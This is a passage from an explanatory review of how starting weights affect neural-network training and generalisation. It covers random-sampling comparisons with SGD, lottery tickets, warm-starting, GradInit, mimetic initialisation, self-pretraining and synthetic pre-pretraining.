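Random ReLU networks had low complexity at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose dramatically with larger weights or more layers. Width made no difference. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low, and layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise, and it was practically useless even after training.

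They report that a network's complexity before training correlates strongly with its complexity afterwards. They also found that architectures that start out more complex can do better on tasks such as modular arithmetic, so a preference for simplicity is not always an advantage.

These results fit the behaviour of Mehta's sine network, which memorised its training images without generalising when its first-layer weights started large. But they can't explain why a large starting scale also hurts bias-free ReLU classifiers. Rescaling those networks doesn't change the classes they predict, so random sampling gives the same classifiers at every scale. The starting scale must therefore affect their generalisation through training.

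### Does SGD find the same functions as random sampling?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the functions that SGD finds with those that random sampling would find. In their main experiment, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to separate even digits from odd. They did this from a million random starts, stopping each run at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy. They then recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images and treated each distinct list of labels as one function.

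Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long. Mingard and colleagues therefore used a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of an infinitely wide random network, to estimate how often each function would appear among random networks that fit the data.

SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Gaussian process 1.61%. Of the about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Labellings found by both methods made up 97.7% of SGD's results. The agreement also held for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews.

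Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for functions that generalise is mostly present before training, and that the optimiser has a smaller effect. That seems fair for these tasks, but they were easy. When both methods label about 98 of 100 images correctly and tend to miss the same hard ones, they will often produce identical lists of labels. The comparison also relies on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, where training can succeed without changing the features.

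### Drawing weights until they fit

With only a few training examples, networks can be sampled at random without an approximation. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, with a method they call guess-and-check. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until a network classified every training example correctly. If each guess labelled the images at random, fitting 16 two-class examples would take about 65,000 guesses, and fitting 32 about 4 billion.

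Chiang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images using 2 to 32 examples. This network can fit all its training examples and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, but the networks found by guessing weights generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. To explain this, they proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among all the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't.

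Chiang and colleagues compared guessed networks with SGD-trained ones only when their training losses, computed after rescaling the weights, were similar. They note that SGD would have done much better without this matching, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced most of the apparent equality to a poor starting scale. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

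| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | He initialisation | 96.3% |

Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its outputs are also large. Once SGD has classified every training image correctly, the loss is tiny and the gradients nearly vanish, so training effectively stops with the boundary between the classes still close to some of the images. He initialisation uses smaller weights, and SGD then keeps moving the boundary away from those images. The scale of the initial weights made no difference to guess-and-check, as expected for ReLU networks.

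Chiang's experiment still shows that random networks that fit a few training images do far better than chance. But Peleg and Hein's result means the best solutions take up little of the available space, and SGD finds them anyway if the initial weights have the right scale. With 16 training images, a good initial scale cut SGD's error from 16.4% to 3.7%.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but their cross-entropy was not zero, so training could continue. This further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks were about as good as those trained from ordinary random weights.

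### What changes with more data

Guess-and-check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 by applying the Wang–Landau algorithm, a counting method from physics, to networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The algorithm changes a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. It steers away from combinations it has already visited often, so it also reaches the very rare settings that fit all the training data. The longest runs took almost four weeks.

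The table gives the most common test accuracy among the settings that fit the training data, along with the accuracy from gradient descent. Both columns are for the smallest of their three networks on ten-class problems. The last column is calculated from these accuracies:

| Data set | Training images | Random fit | Gradient descent | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
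| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that gradient descent's lead shrank as the data grew, from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. They suggest that this reconciles the small-sample results of Peleg and Hein with *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), which favours the volume hypothesis. That study used more data and found that the most common kinds of solution generally did better than those found by SGD, especially in narrow networks.

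The reconciliation is less convincing when gradient descent's lead is measured as a ratio of errors. A lead in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the lead grew as a ratio. On Fashion-MNIST, it shrank by both measures. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

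The effect of network size is just as unsettled. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, wider networks did better with SGD but not with guess-and-check, and extra depth generally made guess-and-check worse. Pakman and colleagues mostly found better random fits in wider networks and mixed effects of depth. In 2025, theorists studied matrix factorisation, where a product of matrices has to recover a table of numbers from partial information. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, which makes it inferior to gradient descent in this setting. They also proved that it generalises better with added depth, meaning more matrices multiplied together, which is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw on images.

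### Large regions and good solutions

In a space with many dimensions, small differences in width become huge differences in volume. A region 1% wider in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, estimated the volumes of regions with low training loss by moving away from a trained network's weights in 500 random directions and measuring how far they could go before the loss passed a threshold.

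They first trained networks on correctly labelled images plus some wrongly labelled ones. The resulting weights also fitted the correct images, but they generalised badly and usually sat in much smaller regions than weights trained on the correct images alone. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding wrongly labelled images equal to about 3% of the data was generally enough to shrink the region noticeably. This helps explain why an ordinary random start is unlikely to lead SGD to a very bad solution, and why Liu and colleagues had to start from weights that had memorised random labels to reach one.

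Fan and colleagues then trained networks on much more correctly labelled data and measured the size of their regions using the loss on only a small part of that data. These networks generalised far better than networks trained on the small part alone, yet their regions were smaller. With little data, the largest regions therefore contain mediocre solutions, and the best solutions are hard to find. Adding data shrinks almost every region, but those of the mediocre solutions shrink faster.

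The volume estimates are rough because they cover only the part of each region that a straight line can reach, and they depend heavily on the few directions in which the region extends farthest. The pattern also failed in some cases on modular addition, where training found solutions with smaller regions than those of solutions from larger data sets.

### Starting from weights trained on part of the data

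Starting weights can also harm generalisation when they come from training on correct labels. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), Ash and Adams trained a ResNet-18 on half of the CIFAR-10 training data until it fitted that half, then continued on the full set. This is called warm-starting, and it is appealing when data arrive in stages. The final network fitted all the training data, but with SGD it reached a validation accuracy of only 51.7%, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on the full set from fresh random weights. With Adam, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%.

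Both networks saw the same images by the end, so the gap comes from what the first stage did to the weights. Ash and Adams's remedy, called shrink-and-perturb, changes every weight before the second stage:

new starting weight = λ × trained weight + small random noise

With λ = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.3 plus noise. In a bias-free ReLU network with three layers of weights, the shrinking alone multiplies every output by 0.6³, or about 0.22, and leaves the predicted classes unchanged. But it makes the network less confident about the old images, so they produce sizeable gradients again and the new images no longer dominate the updates. Shrinking the weights and adding noise closed most of the gap and still took less training than a fresh start. The warm-started network had therefore learned something useful, and much of the harm came from the size of its weights.

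Resetting only part of a network can help for similar reasons. Zaidi and colleagues compared several ways of reinitialising weights during training across more than 15,000 image classifiers. Reinitialisation consistently improved generalisation when training used no other regularisation, but added little or nothing when weight decay, data augmentation and the learning-rate schedule were well tuned. These same techniques also remove the effect of a badly scaled random start.

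### Lottery tickets

The experiments so far provide little evidence about whether the exact starting values matter. Frankle and Carbin tested this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a network, removed the connections with the smallest final weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and trained again. After several rounds, the networks had at most 10–20% of the original connections, but they learned at least as fast as the full network and matched its test accuracy.

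Frankle and Carbin then kept the same connections but gave them new random starting values. These networks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy than those with the original values. In a small MNIST network with 21% of its weights left, test accuracy was about half a percentage point higher with the original values, although both versions could fit the training data perfectly. Frankle and Carbin compared the successful combinations of connections and starting values to winning lottery tickets.

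The result depends on training as well as on the random starting values. Frankle and Carbin chose which connections to keep based on the weights that training produced from those same starting values, so the connections were matched to them. Newly drawn values don't have that match, even if they are just as good on their own. The experiment therefore doesn't show that some sets of starting values are better than others for a full network.

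Later work also narrowed the claim. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found in 2019 that the original values had no advantage over new ones when training used a larger learning rate. In deeper image classifiers, the original values no longer worked, so Frankle and others had to reset the weights to their values from slightly later in training, by which point they were not purely random. Zhou and colleagues found that the signs of the original values mattered much more than their exact sizes.

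Training can produce a network that generalises well just by selecting among random weights. In one experiment, researchers gave every connection of a VGG-19 eight random values and let training choose among them without changing any. The network reached 91% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. A good combination was therefore available among the random values, but training needed labelled images to choose a value for each of the network's millions of connections.

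## What can be done when there is no large pretrained model to start from?

Researchers without a pretrained model can still improve on ordinary random weights. Among methods that need no outside data, first training the network to fill in hidden parts of its own training inputs has produced the largest gains. Arranging the random weights in patterns copied from trained networks has raised the accuracy of small image transformers by about five percentage points, but by much less under a stronger training recipe. Adjusting only the scale of the weights takes little extra work and mostly makes training faster or more stable.

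A suitable pretrained model may not exist because the data are unusual, as with three-dimensional MRI scans, or because the architecture is new. Sometimes one exists but its licence forbids the intended use. These problems often arise with small scientific or medical data sets, where good initial weights matter most.

### What a pretrained start supplies

Pretrained weights provide both useful features, such as detectors for edges and textures, and a suitable scale for each layer. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) separated the two in *Transfusion*. They trained ResNet-50 to find a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, starting from ordinary random weights, weights pretrained on ImageNet, or a mixture they called Mean Var. For Mean Var, they drew each weight at random from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights in that layer, which keeps the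 scale but destroys the features.

They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random eye that needs referral above a random eye that doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Training images | Random weights | Pretrained scale only | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | not tested | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
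| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, copying the scale alone gave 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained from pretraining. With 100,000 images, pretraining gave hardly any gain. Copying the scale also made training much faster.

Using a smaller network also recovered much of the gain from pretraining. Two plain convolutional networks, each about a third the size of ResNet-50, scored 93.6% when trained from random weights on 5,000 images, and pretraining them added at most 0.3 points. Switching to either one recovered 1.4 of the 2.4 points that ResNet-50 lost without pretraining.

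Some features can be computed from a formula. Raghu and colleagues initialised ResNet-50's first layer with Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that each respond to edges at a particular angle. The network then trained as fast as it did with a pretrained first layer.

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, repeated the three-way comparison on five medical data sets. They included DeiT-S, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between them through attention. The scores below are averages of five runs. The measure differs between data sets, but 1 is always perfect:

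| Data set | Images | ResNet-50: random | Scale only | Pretrained | DeiT-S: random | Scale only | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 3,662 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 |
| Skin lesions | about 25,000 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
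| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

The scale of the pretrained weights explains nearly all of ResNet-50's small gain on lymph node tissue, but almost none of its gain on the small retina set. On skin lesions, copying only the scale did worse than ordinary random initialisation. DeiT-S needed the pretrained features on every data set. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that *Transfusion* described the special case of convolutional networks trained on large data sets that look very different from ImageNet.

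That doesn't explain why scale helped so much with Raghu and colleagues' 10,000 retina images. Learning-rate tuning may be part of the reason. Matsoukas and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and used a higher one for the random start, while Raghu and colleagues used standard settings throughout. A well-chosen learning rate can partly make up for a badly chosen scale, which would leave less for the pretrained scale to improve.

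### How far random weights get with enough data

He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, tested how far training from scratch could go on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 training photographs in which a network has to find and name every object. They kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for pretrained networks, apart from the normalisation layers and the length of training. Results are in average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects and placing boxes around them accurately. For a detector built on ResNet-50:

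| Training steps | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

When training stopped at 180,000 steps, a common choice for pretrained networks, the pretrained network scored 3.5 points higher than the one trained from scratch. After 540,000 steps, the advantage had disappeared. Even then, the network trained from scratch had seen fewer images in total, because pretraining had already gone through all of ImageNet about 100 times.

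Reducing the number of COCO images eventually produced a gap that longer training could not close:

| COCO images | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 1,000 images, the randomly started network reached as low a training loss as the pretrained one, though more slowly, so its lower AP reflects poorer generalisation. The settings favoured pretraining, but tuning them for the random start raised its AP only to 5.4. Pretraining therefore improved generalisation when images were scarce, whereas its benefit with plentiful images was faster training.

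The number of images is only a rough guide to where this change happens, because some datasets have more labelled objects per image than others. On PASCAL VOC, another detection task, training from scratch reached only 77.6 against 82.7 with pretraining, despite having 15,000 images. But a VOC image contains 2.3 objects on average, compared with about seven in a COCO image. VOC therefore has about 34,500 labelled objects, between the 24,500 in 3,500 COCO images and the 70,000 in 10,000 COCO images.

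The COCO threshold is a poor guide for vision transformers. All of these detectors were convolutional, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer, still gained a lot from pretraining on more than 300,000 images of lymph node tissue.

### Tuning the scale by hand

The simplest remedy is to try multiplying the starting weights by different constants, retune the learning rate for each, and keep the version that does best on validation data. The gain depends on the rest of the training recipe. It was large in Yeom's experiments with an output multiplier but disappeared under Das's well-tuned recipe.

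A medical competition entry shows how hard it is to credit a success to the starting scale. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Pediatric Brain Tumor Segmentation*, trained a three-dimensional convolutional network to mark the parts of children's brain tumours on MRI scans. They drew the weights from a bell curve with mean zero and variance

(2/n_in)^α

Setting α = 1 gives He initialisation, and a larger α gives smaller weights. For a layer with 1,728 inputs per unit, the standard deviation of the weights is 0.034 at α = 1, 0.0063 at α = 1.5 and 0.0012 at α = 2.

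Li and colleagues' models took first place on the competition's validation leaderboard. They scored 0.928 for the whole tumour on the Dice measure, where 1 means the predicted and true regions overlap perfectly. But Li and colleagues don't report which α they used, and they include no ablation comparing their small starting weights with standard ones.

They also doubled the width of the network's first half, added an attention mechanism and a different kind of convolution, penalised false positives, and corrected the predictions afterwards using known properties of MRI scans. They attribute a 2–4% gain in Dice to the widening alone.

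They chose small initial weights on the grounds that small weights favour reasoning over memorising. The evidence for that comes mainly from artificial tasks, which are very different from marking tumours. The standard version of their network also normalises the signal after every convolution, so the caveat about batch normalisation in Yeom's experiments applies here too. A useful test would compare several values of α and change nothing else except the learning rate.

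### Adjusting the scale by gradient

A network with many layers has too many initial weight scales to tune by hand. In 2019, Dauphin and Schoenholz proposed MetaInit, which adjusts them automatically by minimising the gradient quotient. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) explains this quotient as the relative change in the gradient after one step of gradient descent. If a weight's gradient falls from 2 to 1.5, the relative change is 0.25. A quotient near zero means that the loss is nearly linear around the starting weights, so the first steps change the loss by about as much as the gradient predicts.

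MetaInit doesn't need the task's data. It feeds the network random noise and adjusts the overall size of each block of weights until the gradient quotient, which measures how much the gradient changes after one training step, is low. This objective doesn't measure generalisation. An initialisation where gradients hardly change may resemble the lazy regime, which suits only some tasks.

Zhu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *GradInit*, used the training data instead. Their method puts a multiplier in front of each block of random weights and then repeats these steps:

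1. Compute the gradient on one batch of training examples.
2. If the gradient is too large, change the multipliers to shrink it.
3. Otherwise, take one trial step with the optimiser that will later train the network, measure the loss on a second batch that half overlaps with the first, and change the multipliers to lower that loss.

Without the limit on the gradient, the multipliers could lower the loss just by making the trial step very large. Zhu and colleagues set this limit so that the first SGD step should lower the loss by at most about 0.1. After tuning, they multiply the weights by the final values, discard the multipliers and train normally. The search takes less than 1% of the training time. The random values keep their signs and their proportions within each block, so this is still close to training from scratch.

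They trained image classifiers with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, four times per method. Each cell gives the accuracy after the first epoch and then the best test accuracy over the whole run:

| Start | VGG-19 | ResNet-110 | ResNet-1202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He initialisation | 12.6%, 94.4% | 23.2%, 95.0% | 12.9%, 94.4% |
| He, plus one extra warm-up epoch | 53.5%, 94.7% | 48.7%, 95.1% | 28.1%, 95.4% |
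| MetaInit | 35.1%, 94.6% | 29.0%, 94.8% | 11.7%, 95.0% |
| GradInit | 47.8%, 95.1% | 38.2%, 95.4% | 29.0%, 96.2% |

GradInit raised VGG-19's accuracy by 35 points after one epoch, but by only 0.7 points at the end of training, or 0.4 compared with using an extra warm-up epoch instead. ResNet-1202 benefited more, but its 1,202 layers make it hard to train at all. On ImageNet, GradInit raised ResNet-50's best accuracy from 75.9% to 76.2%.

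Even the small final gains may be slightly overstated. Zhu and colleagues chose the step size for the multipliers by final test accuracy, but didn't tune the scale of the He networks this way. They also give no training accuracies, so the gains could come from a better fit to the training data rather than better generalisation. GradInit's clearest benefit was stability. It let an early type of transformer learn translation without the learning-rate warm-up it normally needs.

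### Copying the structure of trained networks

Tuning the scale leaves the weights independent of one another, without the patterns that training creates among them. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, looked for such patterns in pretrained vision transformers and wrote them into the starting weights of new ones.

How much information one patch takes from another depends on a score. If x and y are the lists of numbers that represent the two patches, the score before scaling is

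x · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · yᵀ

where W_Q and W_K are the layer's query and key weights. With ordinary random weights, the product W_Q · W_Kᵀ favours no particular relation between the patches. In the pretrained networks it often resembled the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the product is exactly 0.7 times the identity. The patch (1, 0) then scores 0.7 with itself, 0.56 with the similar patch (0.8, 0.6), and 0 with (0, 1). Since each patch also carries a code for its position, the network starts out mixing information mostly between similar and nearby patches.

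The value and projection weights, W_V and W_proj, determine what the layer does with the information it collects. Their product tended towards a negative identity matrix. Trockman and Kolter therefore chose starting weights whose products were approximately

W_Q · W_Kᵀ ≈ 0.7 · Z₁ + 0.7 · I

W_V · W_proj ≈ 0.4 · Z₂ − 0.4 · I

where I is the identity matrix and Z₁ and Z₂ are random. A standard matrix factorisation splits each product into its two sets of weights. They called the method mimetic initialisation, and it also requires position codes built from sine waves. For ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the test accuracies were:

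| Data set and training | Default start | Mimetic start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 epochs | 86.07% | 90.78% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 epochs | 60.94% | 67.33% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 epochs | 45.24% | 50.87% |
| SVHN, 100 epochs | 96.40% | 96.79% |
| ImageNet, 150 epochs, simple recipe | 67.80% | 71.92% |
| ImageNet, 300 epochs, stronger recipe | 72.08% | 72.65% |

The four constants were tuned on CIFAR-10, so the similar gains on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are good evidence that the method works on other image datasets. Every part of the method contributed. Applying only one of the two products lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by two to four points, and reversing the minus sign lowered it by 1.7.

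In another test, Trockman and Kolter copied the attention weights and position codes from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.15%, compared with 91.38% for their formula in the same network. The useful part of the pretrained layers was apparently their general pattern. They left the rest of the network random in both cases, so the result doesn't show that a formula can replace pretraining.

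The researchers report no training accuracies, so it is harder to tell whether the method improves generalisation or only speeds up training. They expected the biggest gains on the smallest data sets, as a better inductive bias would produce, but didn't find that pattern on subsets of CIFAR-10. The small gain under the stronger ImageNet training recipe suggests that a good recipe provides much of the same benefit. Language models gained less, with perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles falling from 28.87 to 28.21.

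Later experiments support a lasting benefit for some layers. In *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, Trockman and Kolter (2026) trained separate networks on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of epochs. Mimetic initialisation of attention and convolution layers still gave an advantage in the long runs. They also tested a new method for feed-forward layers, found by comparing about 10,000 tiny trained networks, which adds a small constant to every weight in the first of the two feed-forward steps. In a convolutional network, this helped considerably in runs of 10 to 20 epochs, but most of the benefit was gone in runs of 50.

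Mimetic initialisation has also helped state space models, which read a sequence while updating a running summary of it. According to *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024), this initialisation let Mamba, one such model, learn to copy strings of the training length much faster and generalise better.

A network with mimetic initialisation still trains from scratch, because none of its weights come from earlier training. But someone had to train other networks to find the pattern it imitates, which limits the method's use for a completely new architecture.

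### Training on the task's own inputs first

A network can learn from the inputs in its training set as well as from the labels. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) used a two-stage method called self-pretraining. The network first learns to predict either hidden parts of the training inputs or the next item in each sequence. It then trains on the labels as usual, starting from the weights learned in the first stage. In the version with hidden parts, they hid 50% of the pixels in images and 15% of the characters in text.

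They tested it on Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks with long inputs. ListOps requires working out nested lists of operations. The image task presents CIFAR-10 pictures in grey as a single line of 1,024 pixels, so the network isn't told which pixels are neighbours. PathX tests whether a network can trace a path in a picture, and PathX-256 is a larger version. Amos and colleagues compared a transformer with S4, a state space model designed for long sequences:

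| Task | Transformer, random start | Transformer, self-pretrained | S4, random start | S4, self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 47.90% | 61.49% | 59.60% | 61.25% |
| Film reviews | 79.08% | 91.02% | 86.82% | 90.34% |
| Images | 75.04% | 86.04% | 88.65% | 89.36% |
| PathX | 84.72% | 92.98% | 96.35% | 96.94% |
| Average of six tasks | 74.28% | 86.21% | 86.09% | 86.75% |
| PathX-256 | too costly | too costly | 67.82% | 87.11% |

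S4 outperformed the transformer by 12 points when both started from random weights, but the difference almost disappeared with self-pretraining. S4's advantage came partly from its carefully designed structure and starting weights, and Amos and colleagues found that most of this design became unnecessary after self-pretraining. Comparing a new architecture with others only from random weights may therefore mostly measure how well its designers chose the starting weights.

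Self-pretraining raised the transformer's average on the six tasks by about 12 points, to 86.21%. The headline gain is larger because it compares this result with the 53.66% average that earlier researchers had reported for a randomly initialised transformer. About 20 points of that gain came from using a larger transformer with a better way of encoding positions, and appeared even when it was trained from random weights.

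Longer training doesn't explain those 12 points. Amos and colleagues trained the baselines until validation performance stopped improving for several epochs, and they report that self-pretraining also did better when both methods used the same amount of computation. The advantage grew when they trained S4 on less data. These results suggest that self-pretraining improves generalisation, but without training accuracies we can't be certain that both networks fitted the labels equally well.

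The transformer improved by more than 13 points on ListOps, which is odd because the numbers in the lists are random and a network can rarely work out a hidden one. Perhaps the first stage teaches the transformer to track which brackets and operations belong together, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

Strictly speaking, the second stage of self-pretraining is not training from scratch, because its starting weights have already been trained on data. But those data all come from the task itself, so anyone with a training set can use the method. In Ash and Adams's warm-start experiment, training first on half of the labelled images harmed the final network. Self-pretraining instead uses all the inputs and no labels, but nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

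### Training first on synthetic data

Someone with too little data can also generate artificial data. In pre-pretraining, a language model trains briefly on artificial sequences before it trains on ordinary text. These sequences can come from k-Shuffle Dyck, a bracket language in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later, but pairs of different kinds may overlap, as in "( [ ( ] ) )".

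Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested this on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model from random weights on artificial sequences for 500 steps, reset the optimiser, and continued on ordinary text, usually for 10,000 steps. The extra stage added about 5% to the number of training steps.

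At the three smaller sizes, they tried the bracket language with four mixtures of web text, code and mathematics. The average score on ten benchmarks rose by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations. The mean gains were 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points for models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. As a control, they spent the 500 steps on ordinary text instead. This changed the mean by between −0.2 and 0.4 points, so the benefit came from the artificial data rather than the additional steps.

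Most of these results come from single runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if it exceeds the variation between checkpoints, but checkpoints from one run share a seed, so that variation doesn't measure how much the result would change with another seed. They repeated only one combination with three seeds. The consistent direction of the results across most combinations is better evidence than the size of any single gain.

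The benefit is probably mostly faster learning. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the artificial stage saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary training. Language models of this size are far from fitting their training text perfectly, so a higher score mainly means that they have learned more from the same amount of text. The gain lasted through 100 billion tokens, so it is unlikely to be just a brief head start.

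Researchers disagree about what the artificial stage teaches. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) attributes the benefit to a structural bias that carries over from bracket languages to human grammar. Their own larger models didn't support this explanation, because benchmark scores didn't consistently rise with the ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The gains appeared only with artificial tasks that made models better at finding and repeating something from much earlier in a text.

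Artificial data without any grammar can work too. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a small version of GPT-2 improved when it was first trained on simple list operations. Learning to remove repeated items while keeping the order, so that 1 2 2 becomes 1 2, improved its later predictions of both English and code. Learning to sort lists helped only with English.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) takes the idea further by not choosing a task at all. It proposes passing random noise through a randomly chosen program, then passing the output through another, and so on. Noise has no pattern to learn, but each program can add patterns. The paper proves that, under carefully controlled conditions, repeating the process makes the data richer and brings it closer to an ideal mixture that contains every pattern a computer can produce, although the data may never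 reach it.

Pre-pretraining is not training from scratch, even though it uses no real data. There is also little direct evidence that it works for the small medical or scientific data sets where a better start would help most. Yamaguchi's models were then trained on billions of tokens, and most of the gain disappeared when those tokens included no web text.

### Learning the starting weights from related tasks

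If many related tasks are available, a researcher can use them to search for starting weights that suit the whole family of tasks, an approach called meta-learning. A typical procedure trains a network briefly on one task, measures its performance, changes the starting weights to improve that performance, and repeats this with other tasks.

The earlier two-weight regression example shows why learning an initialisation from previous tasks can improve generalisation. Training on x = (1, 0) alone gives no information about the second weight and never changes it. Suppose that weight's true value was close to 5 in all the previous tasks and is 5.2 in a new one. If the second input has variance 1, starting the weight at zero leaves a squared test error of about 27, while starting it at 5, based on the previous tasks, leaves an error of 0.04.

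*Learned Initializations for Optimizing Coordinate-Based Neural Representations* (2020) applied meta-learning to networks that each represent one image or object by turning a position into a colour. Starting weights learned from other objects in the same class gave better reconstructions of an object when only a few views of it were available.

As a control, the researchers trained another network to produce the same initial output as the meta-learned one, but with different weights. This network was a worse starting point, so a good start depends on how the weights produce the output as well as on the output itself.

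Starting from meta-learned weights is not training from scratch, and it depends on finding tasks that resemble the new one. *Quasi-Monte Carlo Initialization for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this dependence with networks that learn by trial and error in simulated environments. It searched for good starting weights by sampling possible values evenly. The weights it found sped up training in new environments similar to those used in the search, but a standard random start did better in dissimilar ones.
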